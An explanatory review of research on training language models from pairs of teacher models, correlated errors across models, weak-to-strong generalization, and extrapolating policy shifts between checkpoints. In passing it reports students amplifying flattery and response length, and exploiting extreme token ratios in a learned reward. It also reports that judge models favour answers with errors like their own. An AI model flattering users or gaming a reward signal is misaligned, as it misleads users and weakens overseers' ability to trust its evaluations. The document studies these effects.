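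Training on all the pairs together worked less well than training on only the best pair, and training on two pairs in sequence left the student worse than before. So Sun and colleagues trained a separate copy of the student on each pair and merged the results, a method they call Preference Delta Aggregation. Each copy learned a LoRA adapter, a compact update $\Delta W = BA$ to a weight matrix, where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner matrices. The simplest way to merge these updates is to average them. Their own merging method factors each update into $U S V^{T}$, rotates $U$ and $V$ to align as closely as possible with those of a reference adapter, and then averages the three factors separately.

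| Training | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| Two pairs in sequence | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| All pairs together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate training, simple average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate training, aligned average | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Longer training on the best search pair reached only 54.1, so extra training steps don't explain the gain from merging. Averaging itself may explain part of it. When Ettinger and colleagues merged two runs of Olmo 3 that differed only in their random seed, the merged model scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher in mathematics than the individual runs.

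One pair of models seemed to make the student worse. Training on responses from two ZeroSearch models, which are trained to search with a simulated search engine, lowered the student's score on one set of search questions by 1.3 points. This is weak evidence, because other scores on the same questions varied by about three points between random seeds, but Sun and colleagues saw a similar failure with a second family of self-trained search models. They suspect that the larger and smaller ZeroSearch models had trained on simulated searches of different difficulty, and so differed in more than skill.

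Training on helpful pairs also changed how the student searched. Before training, the student checked the information it found in 57% of sampled searches and adapted its search to the results in 24%. After training on a pair from the Search-R1 family, it adapted its search in 89% of cases but checked information in only 5%. A Qwen3 pair had the opposite effect, with 76% checking and 15% adapting. Merging the two adapters gave 61% checking and 57% adapting. The Search-R1 pair produced the best average score of any single pair, even though it almost eliminated checking, which a developer would probably want to keep.

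## When do the teachers' errors cancel, and when do they add up?

Geng and colleagues found that most of the Qwen pairs they tested improved the student, but two made it worse. In both, the two models were much stronger than the student, and the size of the quality gap did not explain the harm. For a much simpler kind of learner, they worked out exactly when a pair helps, which depends on how the two teachers' errors relate to the student's.

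### Learning a direction from two worse ones

In their model, each input is a point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space, and its coordinates follow a standard normal distribution. A flat boundary through the origin separates inputs with correct label 1 from those with correct label 0. The unit vector $\theta^*$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points into the side with label 1. Each classifier has its own vector, perpendicular to its boundary, and mislabels the inputs between its boundary and the correct one. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's vector and $\theta^*$, its error rate is $\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

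Suppose the student has $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, the chosen model C has $\alpha_c = 0.6$ and the rejected model R has $\alpha_r = 0.5$. Their accuracies are 79.5%, 70.5% and 66.7%, so both teachers are less accurate than the student.

Both teachers label every input, and training raises the student's log-probability for C's label minus its log-probability for R's. This is a simplified version of DPO without a reference model. For a single input, the step is $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. It is zero whenever the teachers give the same label, right or wrong, so the student learns only from their disagreements.

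The inputs that a teacher labels 1 lie on its own side of its boundary, so on average they point along its vector. Averaged over many inputs, the steps therefore move the student along the difference between the two unit vectors, $\theta_c - \theta_r$. To see whether this helps, split each vector into a correct part along $\theta^*$ and an error part $e$ at right angles to it:

$$\theta_0 = \alpha_0\theta^* + e_0, \qquad \theta_c = \alpha_c\theta^* + e_c, \qquad \theta_r = \alpha_r\theta^* + e_r.$$

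Differentiating the student's cosine with respect to the amount of training gives its initial rate of change,

$$\kappa = (\theta_c-\theta_r)\cdot\theta^* - \alpha_0\,(\theta_c-\theta_r)\cdot\theta_0.$$

The first product is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, and the second is $\alpha_0(\alpha_c-\alpha_r) + e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)$. Substituting them gives Geng and colleagues' condition for improvement:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\; e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r) > 0.$$

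The useful term is the teachers' quality gap multiplied by the student's room for improvement. The harmful term measures how much of the difference between the teachers' errors lies in the direction of the student's error.

### Three cases

In the example, the useful term is $0.1 \times 0.36 = 0.036$. The student's error part has length $\sqrt{1-0.64} = 0.6$. If C has $s$ more of the student's error than R does, the harmful term is $0.8 \times 0.6 \times s = 0.48s$. The last two columns of the table show the student after it has moved by the full $\theta_c-\theta_r$, assuming the teachers differ in no other errors.

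| $s$ | $\kappa$ | Student's error part (0.6 before) | Accuracy (79.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.6 | 81.3% |
| 0.1 | −0.012 | 0.7 | 79.0% |
| −0.1 | 0.084 | 0.5 | 83.9% |

When both teachers have the student's fault to the same degree, it cancels out of the difference between them. Accuracy rises because the correct part grows while the fault stays the same size. If the better teacher has more of the fault, training amplifies it, and here the added error outweighs the benefit of the quality gap. Training corrects the fault when the better teacher has less of it.

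The student gets worse once $s$ exceeds 0.075. In general, the limit on $s$ is $(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)\sqrt{1-\alpha_0^2}/\alpha_0$, which shrinks as the student improves. With the same teachers, the limit for a 90% accurate student would be only about 0.033.

The harmful term is a sum over all the student's faults, so accuracy can rise while one fault grows. Suppose that arithmetic slips and flattery contribute equally to the student's error, and that C has 0.1 less of the first than R and 0.1 more of the second. The two contributions cancel, $\kappa$ is again 0.036, and the same amount of training raises accuracy to 80.9%, but the flattery component grows by about a quarter. Sycophancy may be a real example, since it can grow with model size, as a later section describes.

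### What high dimensions guarantee

Geng and colleagues argue that the harmful term is usually small because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. If the teachers are random vectors with the given accuracies, their errors will barely overlap with the student's. The researchers calculate that for an 80% accurate student and teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. For the narrower gap in the example above, their formula gives a threshold of about 10,000 dimensions.

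This guarantees an improvement but not a large one. The teachers also have errors that the student lacks, and training adds the difference between these to the student. That does no harm at first, but the damage grows with the square of the distance moved. If $s=0$ and $p$ is the length of $e_c-e_r$, then at the best possible stopping point

$$\left(\frac{\text{correct part}}{\text{error part}}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha_0^2}{1-\alpha_0^2} + \frac{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)^2}{p^2}.$$

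The first term on the right is the student's starting value, so the gain depends on how small $p$ is, and hence on how similar the teachers' errors are to each other. The table compares two such pairs with imitation of C alone. In every row the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's.

| Training | Best accuracy on the way | Accuracy after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 79.5% |
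| Imitating C | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| Pair with errors unrelated to each other | 79.5% | 52.7% |
| Pair in which R's errors are a slightly larger version of C's | 85.4% | 81.4% |

For the pair with unrelated errors, the best possible gain is only 0.03 percentage points, and too much training leaves the student close to guessing. Imitation does better on both measures. In experiments with language models, however, imitating weak responses made students worse, while training on weak pairs improved them. The comparison is loose, since a language model is not a single vector, but it suggests that pairs work in practice because two models from one family make many of the same mistakes, and those mistakes cancel.

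So it helps when the two teachers make the same errors, but it does harm if the better teacher shares more errors with the student than the weaker teacher does. Measurements of real models are relevant to both kinds of overlap.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It compares every pair of models in two sets of published answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and the other from 71 models on 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On average, pairs chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If models picked wrong options at random, the rates would be 12.7% and 33.3%.

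Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. In the extreme case of two related Llama models, one extended to handle images, the wrong answers matched 97% of the time.

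This supports taking both teachers from one family. It also supports choosing a different family from the student's, so that neither teacher shares much of the student's error. Geng and colleagues did not set out to test this advice, but their results fit it. Their Llama-based student improved more with their best Qwen pair than with their Llama pair. But the Qwen models were also better at mathematics, which could explain the difference.

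More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared features such as company. In their regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on the Hugging Face data and 13 points more often on Helm.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compared the agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracies, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

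$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The measure uses the full probabilities that each model gives to the answer options, and it is zero for independent models. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Mistakes in the answer keys may account for part of the rise, because good models will tend to agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

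### Why rising overlap matters for pairs

A better teacher tends to resemble a strong student more closely than a worse teacher does, including in its mistakes, but it also makes fewer mistakes, which has the opposite effect. Suppose that on 100 questions the student gets wrong, the better teacher, C, gets 60 wrong and the worse teacher, R, gets 80 wrong. If each teacher's wrong answers match the student's 70% of the time, the student's mistakes appear 42 times among the chosen responses and 56 times among the rejected ones, so training discourages them. If C's wrong answers still match 70% of the time but R's match only 50%, the student's mistakes appear 42 times among the chosen responses and 40 among the rejected ones. Training still favours the correct answers, because C is right twice as often as R, but it no longer discourages the student's particular mistakes.

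No one seems to have measured these two frequencies for the teachers and students in a delta learning experiment. They would be easy to measure on any test with an answer key, and would be a closer measure of $s$ than the average scores are.

Replacing the size rule with a judge would not necessarily help. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key and found that all nine favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged 71% of the answers from its 7-billion-parameter version correct, and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% against 41%.

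Later evidence on how capability affects error correlation is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from other studies with different questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that, on 62 tasks, the deviations of the two best models, versions of Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.12$), while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. So the best models do not always make similar errors, and the result may depend on the kind of task.

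In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which covered ten benchmarks, models failed together less often when the processes that seemed to generate their answers differed more. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared failures once the researchers held capability and differences in process fixed.

### Errors that every teacher has

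A shared blind spot is a fault that the student and all its teachers have, so that comparing the teachers does not mark it as wrong. An obvious remedy is to add teachers from other families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this would help. They took 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and looked at how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept one is

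$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two models that each accept a quarter of the false claims will both accept 6.3% of them if their errors are independent. This rises to 11.1% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 13.0% if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they used a simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of classifier the order reversed, to 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

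A developer can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" with "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors shared by two models' written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers look the same as confident, correct ones. A developer could run the check on both teachers before training, but passing it would not rule out shared errors.

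Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for problems that every model in a pool of 67 got wrong. The models came from 21 providers and ranged from small open models to the best commercial ones of mid-2026. All 67 gave a wrong answer on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%, so pairwise correlations underestimate how often a whole pool fails together. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and faulty answer keys may again explain some of those cases.

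Whichever C and R were picked from this pool, the chosen responses to those problems would all have wrong final answers. The student could still learn from them, because one wrong solution can be better than another. Geng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yao and others in which training on pairs of wrong answers, with the less wrong one as the chosen response, led to gains on tasks such as writing biographies. But someone or something has to recognize which answer is less wrong, and if C and R make the same mistake for the same reason, neither answer is less wrong than the other.

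### What independent training runs have in common

Checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning are an especially close pair of teachers. They share most of their training history, so most of their errors should cancel. Only the changes from the reinforcement learning run remain, and these may be specific to that run or common to any run from the same starting point.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested this with 18 post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter math models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Math. Most of the runs were public checkpoints from different groups using different data and algorithms. Duan sampled 64 answers per problem from each trained model and measured how much the success rate had risen on problems that the starting model rarely solved (156 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and 249 for Qwen2.5-Math).

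The independent runs largely agreed on which problems improved. Duan estimates from this agreement that an ideal predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the runs' average gains, for both starting models. The agreement held on competition problems from 2025 and 2026, which were newer than the DeepSeek checkpoints' training data.

A single run is much less representative than the average. The part common to all runs accounted for only 28% of the variation in one run's gains on the DeepSeek model and 36% on the Qwen model. Sampling noise accounted for another 5% to 7%, and the rest was specific to the run. Averaging the changes from several runs should preserve the common part and dilute the run-specific part, though Duan did not train any student this way.

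Averaging would not remove faults that every run produces. For example, if the reward in every run favoured longer or more confident answers, all the runs would shift that way and averaging would keep the shift. The experiment measured only whether answers were correct, so it did not test for this.

The common part also depended more on the starting model than on the problems. On 152 problems that both models could sometimes solve, their average gains had a correlation of only 0.25, even though DeepSeek had made its model by further training the Qwen one. The Qwen runs had a much shorter limit on answer length, which may have lowered the correlation. Still, when a small model's improvement is used to teach a different student, the problems on which the small model improved may not be the ones on which the student can improve most.

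### How much of a weak supervisor's error does a strong student copy?

When a student has only one weak teacher, there are no other teachers to cancel that teacher's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case as a stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, used them to label new examples, and fine-tuned larger models from the GPT-4 family on these imperfect labels.

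The students generally became more accurate than their supervisors. The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap each student closed between its supervisor and a model of the student's size trained on correct labels. On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap. On the task closest to preference training, predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, students usually closed only about 10% of it.

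The students still copied some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they repeated some of its errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the performance gap on language tasks and about 5 on the preference task, but finding the peak required correct labels.

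Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models do not easily fit the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. In early experiments with different kinds of error, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

They also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% on language tasks, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It worked less well when the two models were close in size. The method relies on the student already being right, so it would also reinforce the student's errors where the supervisor's labels are correct.

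Goel and colleagues later measured this copying in open models, using four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 tasks. They looked at questions the supervisor got wrong but the student could answer correctly when trained on true labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student answered 71.9% of these correctly. Each question had only two possible answers, so it repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28%. The student gained more on tasks where its mistakes were initially less like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

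Theoretical work since then explains how a student can make fewer errors than its labels contain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the existing explanations by the advantage they attribute to the student: greater capacity, stronger regularization or earlier stopping. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a case where both capacity and stopping time matter. Their images contain signals that are easy or hard to learn, much as a dog's face may be easier to recognize than its tail. The weak model can use only the easy signals, so it does no better than chance on images with only a hard signal.

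Many images contain both signals, and the weak model labels these mostly correctly. The strong model learns from them that the tail also indicates a dog, and can then correct the weak model's labels on images where only the tail is visible. Oh and colleagues prove that with enough data, the strong model's error falls almost to zero while the model still disagrees with some of its training labels. In their experiments, continuing to train the strong model until it fitted every label raised its error back to near the weak model's level.

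In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculate how large the benefit can be in another simple type of network. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. For more complicated targets or other stopping times, the benefit is smaller and can disappear.

In Oh and colleagues' example, the student avoids the weak model's errors because they follow no pattern that it could learn early. If the weak model instead labelled every image showing only a tail as a cat, its errors would follow a consistent rule, and more data would make that rule easier to learn. Imitating C would then teach the student the error. With a pair of teachers, if C and R both make this mistake, they give every such image the same label and it has no effect on the student. But the pair does not teach the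 correct label either, so a student that already makes this mistake will keep making it.

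## Can the change between two checkpoints be carried beyond the later one?

Preference pairs contain only text that two models happened to write. A developer who has the models themselves can also compute how probable any other text is under each of them, including text by the student. If the two are one model before and after a stage of training, the comparison measures what that stage changed:

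$$\Delta(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x).$$

This policy shift is 0.69 for a response that training made twice as probable and −0.69 for one that it made half as probable. If the stage was reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the implicit-reward identity behind DPO lets us use the shift in place of the reward that the stage maximized, so we can also use it to train another model. The shift only approximates that reward, because real runs stop short of the optimum and change other things too. But it gives a score for every token instead of only the finished answer, and we can compute it without an answer key.

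Following a small model's shift can move a student in the opposite direction from imitating the model. Suppose that at some point in a solution, a small model checked its work 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and 20% afterwards, while a larger student already does so 30% of the time. Imitating the trained small model would lower the student's rate to 20%. Following the shift multiplies the student's odds of checking by 2.25, the same factor by which the small model's odds rose, and takes the student from 30% to 49%.

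Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, used the shift this way for chat models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with DPO, which raised its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 2.4 to only 4.0. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of responses so that the log-ratio between it and its starting point matched the small model's shift multiplied by a constant. The larger model's score rose from 39.7 to 49.6, whereas training it directly with DPO gave a score of 39.3. Zhu and colleagues could not explain why the effect was so much larger in the stronger model.

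### Direct-OPD

Feng and colleagues apply the shift to text that the student writes during training, instead of a fixed dataset. Their method, Direct-OPD (July 2026), takes a small model from before and after reinforcement learning and then repeats four steps:

1. The student starts answering a prompt and stops after at most 2,000 tokens.
2. At each position, both versions of the small model compute the probabilities of the tokens that the student considers most likely.
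3. Each of these tokens $v$ receives the small model's shift at that position as its reward, $\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(v\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v\mid s)}$, where $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far.
4. The student raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, while a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$ holds it near its starting point.

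No step checks whether the answer is right. The token rewards add up exactly to the shift of the whole response, but the training step credits each token with only its own reward, not the rewards of the text that follows.

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the size of the shift, which depends on how strictly the small model's own training limited drift. That strictness can't be determined from the two checkpoints, so Feng and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ during training. They raise it by 1% when the average reward on the student's likely tokens is positive and lower it by 1% when the average is negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5.

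Their main small model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which reinforcement learning had turned into JustRL. The table shows this model's scores before and after reinforcement learning, and the students' scores before and after Direct-OPD.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, 1.5B | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
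| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student provides the best comparison. As described earlier, it fell to about 50 when it imitated the trained teacher, but it rose to 63.1 when it followed the same teacher's shift. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gain of six points is about two problems. The result is convincing because all three students improved on both tests, including the two students that were already better than the teacher.

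A second teacher pair from a different training pipeline also worked, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter student to 59.0 and the 7-billion one from 56.3 to 61.2 on AIME 2024. This makes it less likely that the method depends on something peculiar to JustRL, but it does not show a weak model improving a stronger one, because that teacher scored 72.5. When the student and teacher had different styles of reasoning, their most probable tokens overlapped little even after training, which suggests that the student was not turning into a copy of the teacher.

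### What it costs

Reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps on 32 A100 GPUs took about 160 hours with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours with the 7-billion-parameter model. The transfer added about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. Training the small model and transferring its shift therefore took roughly 5,150 GPU-hours, compared with 10,240 for training the large model directly. The transfer also gave the large model higher accuracy than direct training for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The shift from an early checkpoint at 300 steps was less useful than shifts from later checkpoints.

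Feng and colleagues' 4-hour transfer brought Qwen3 1.7B to about the level that another group had reached by direct reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs for at least a week. But the 4 hours don't include the training of JustRL, which others had already done. The saving is that large only when a suitable pair of checkpoints already exists, or when one small training run can be reused for many students.

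### Where the shift misleads

A student that earns more of this reward does not necessarily solve more problems. When Feng and colleagues varied the KL penalty, a higher average reward was associated with higher accuracy for some teacher-student pairs and lower accuracy for others. The best fixed penalty also differed between pairs.

Training on longer responses gave worse results. After 40 steps, a student trained on responses of up to 2,000 tokens scored 48.8 on the AIME problems, while one trained on up to 6,000 tokens scored 45.6. The second student had moved further in the direction of the teacher's shift, so it had followed the signal more closely but gained less. The first student's behavior had also changed well beyond the 2,000th token, although it had never trained on responses that long.

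Feng and colleagues suspect that the late parts of long responses are unlike anything the small models would write, so the ratio between the models' probabilities means little there. Suppose that reinforcement learning raises a token's probability from one in a hundred million to one in a million. Its reward is 4.6, almost seven times that of a token whose probability doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the small model would still almost never write it. A change that large may be an accident of training that nobody rewarded. The KL penalty helps somewhat by keeping the student near text it would have written anyway, but too strong a penalty also prevents it from learning the useful part of the shift.

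### Going past the teacher

Direct-OPD adds a small model's change to a different student. If the student is instead the teacher's own earlier checkpoint, it can retrace the teacher's path and continue past the end. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, did this without any training, by moving the model's parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{after}} + a\,(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}),$$

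where "before" is the SFT checkpoint and "after" is the same model following DPO or reinforcement learning. Their method is called ExPO. If quality was still rising when training stopped, a small further step in the same direction should raise it more. The argument says nothing about large steps.

ExPO improved all twelve open models it was tested on, raising their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The value of $a$, chosen for each model with the help of a separate reward model, was between 0.1 and 0.5. ExPO failed when the later model had not been trained from the earlier one, and when the earlier model was a base model and the later one was its SFT version.

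A further experiment shows that extrapolation can amplify a spurious feature, in this case the length of responses. A model trained with DPO on a fifth of a preference dataset rose from 12.9% to 21.3% after extrapolation, beating the 17.3% of a model trained on all of it. For a model trained on two fifths of the data, extrapolation added only two points, and even a small $a$ made the responses much longer. The chosen responses averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, and Zheng and colleagues think the extra training had taught this model to exploit that difference. If so, the change in its parameters was partly a change towards longer responses, which extrapolation then amplified.

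Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, moved the extrapolation from parameters to probabilities. They start from the fact that ordinary on-policy distillation is mathematically the same as reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(\pi_{\text{after}}/\pi_{\text{before}})$ and a KL penalty of equal weight. Multiplying the reward by a factor $\lambda$ gives the optimum

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

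At $\lambda = 0$ the student stays at the earlier checkpoint, and at $\lambda = 1$ it matches the teacher. Values above 1 take it past the teacher, a setting Yang and colleagues call ExOPD. If training raised the share of responses with some trait from 10% to 20%, the ideal student would have it in 14% of responses at $\lambda = 0.5$, 23% at 1.25, 27% at 1.5 and 36% at 2.

*$D^2$-OPD* (2026) compares this target with that of Direct-OPD. Both use the teacher's shift, but Direct-OPD starts from the student and need not pass through the teacher. When the student is the teacher's earlier checkpoint, the two formulas are identical, with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$.

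In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled each back into the original. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher, after RL | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Parameter extrapolation (ExPO) | 45.8 | 61.0 |
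| Distillation, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The student outscored its teacher by two points in mathematics and one in programming. More reinforcement learning would not have closed the gap quickly for the mathematics teacher, since another 100 steps raised its score only to 46.9. A single student that learned from both teachers also outscored each in its own subject, with 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in programming.

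Students trained with ExOPD did not match a much stronger teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6 with ordinary distillation and 45.3 with ExOPD. The default reference here was the student's own starting point, so the ratio also included differences between the large and small models that were unrelated to reinforcement learning. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, using the teacher's own earlier checkpoint as the reference improved the results but required running another model.

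At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to tokens with extremely large ratios, which the student learns to exploit. *REOPD* (2026) similarly criticizes using one $\lambda$ for every token, because it multiplies the unreliable extremes along with the rest.

### Larger λ in other hands

Later experiments have given mixed results. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared ExOPD with ordinary distillation for five combinations of teacher and student. ExOPD was better in the four with Qwen3 teachers, by 1.3 to 4.3 points on average. With a teacher from another family, Xiaomi's MiMo, it was 6.3 points worse. No student trained with ExOPD surpassed its teacher's average score.

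The measured benefit of extrapolation can depend on the evaluation's length limit for answers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, repeated one of Yang and colleagues' mathematics set-ups in a shorter run. Larger values of $\lambda$ lowered accuracy when answers were cut off at 16,000 tokens, the limit Yang and colleagues had used, but raised it when the limit was 32,000. Extrapolation had made the answers longer, so more of them were cut off at the lower limit.

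In the same study, Li, Jiang and colleagues directly tested how $\lambda$ affects whether a student picks up its teacher's fault. They trained teachers to return lists that stopped one item early about 20% of the time. When the student almost never made this mistake itself, the usual form of on-policy distillation hardly passed it on within 42 training steps, and raising $\lambda$ to 1.4 made a difference in only one run. This is because the student learns from text it writes itself, so training almost never reinforces a token the student almost never writes, however often the teacher would write it.

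This changed when the student had even a little of the fault. A student that stopped early in 1.3% of its lists rose to about the teacher's rate at $\lambda = 1$, and to about half of all lists at $\lambda = 1.4$. Another student, which began at 3.8%, rose to only a little over a third at $\lambda = 1.4$. The formula predicts this difference, because a rarer fault in the student means a larger change from student to teacher, and $\lambda$ multiplies that change.

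The protection for students without the fault also depended partly on the length of the run. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the fault even at $\lambda = 1$. A student could also learn a fault along with a wanted change. One student often ran past the end of its list, and using the faulty teacher to correct this also taught it to stop early. With $\lambda = 1.4$, it stopped early almost every time.

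### Moving the internal states

Instead of extrapolating a model's output probabilities, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, extrapolate its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. Their September 2026 method, RIDE, runs the teacher and its earlier checkpoint on the student's text. It then trains the student's hidden state at each layer towards

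$$h^* = h_{\text{after}} + (\lambda - 1)(h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}).$$

The RIDE paper gives two reasons for working with hidden states. First, the model's last step, which turns hidden states into token probabilities, strongly reduces much of what reinforcement learning changed. In the model examined, the directions that held 80% of the change in the final hidden states accounted for only 30% of the change in the outputs. Second, ExOPD estimates its reward from one randomly sampled token at each position, and extrapolation multiplies the variance of the added part by $(\lambda-1)^2$. RIDE computes its target without sampling a token.

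The comparison of the methods covers four models, each with a teacher trained from it with reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over three mathematics tests, with $\lambda = 1.25$ for ExOPD and RIDE.

| Model | Before RL | Teacher | Imitating outputs | ExOPD | Imitating hidden states | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
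| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 18.3 |

RIDE slightly outperformed the teacher on all four models, though on three of them its lead was smaller than the typical variation between training runs. ExOPD fell short of every teacher. These results don't refute Yang and colleagues, because here even ordinary imitation of outputs left three of the four students worse than before, whereas in their experiments it fully recovered the teacher's ability. Reinforcement learning had also improved Qwen3 4B by only 2.8 points here, compared with about 30 in their mathematics experiment, so there was less change to extrapolate.

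Control experiments support the claim that the direction matters, but less strongly than the method's name implies. On the R1 model, RIDE gained 1.9 points over imitation of hidden states. A displacement of the same size in a random direction gained 0.5 points, and one towards the earlier checkpoint lost 0.6. $\lambda$ also doesn't set the distance precisely. When the target was 1.25 times the teacher's change, the student moved about 1.69 times that change along the same direction.

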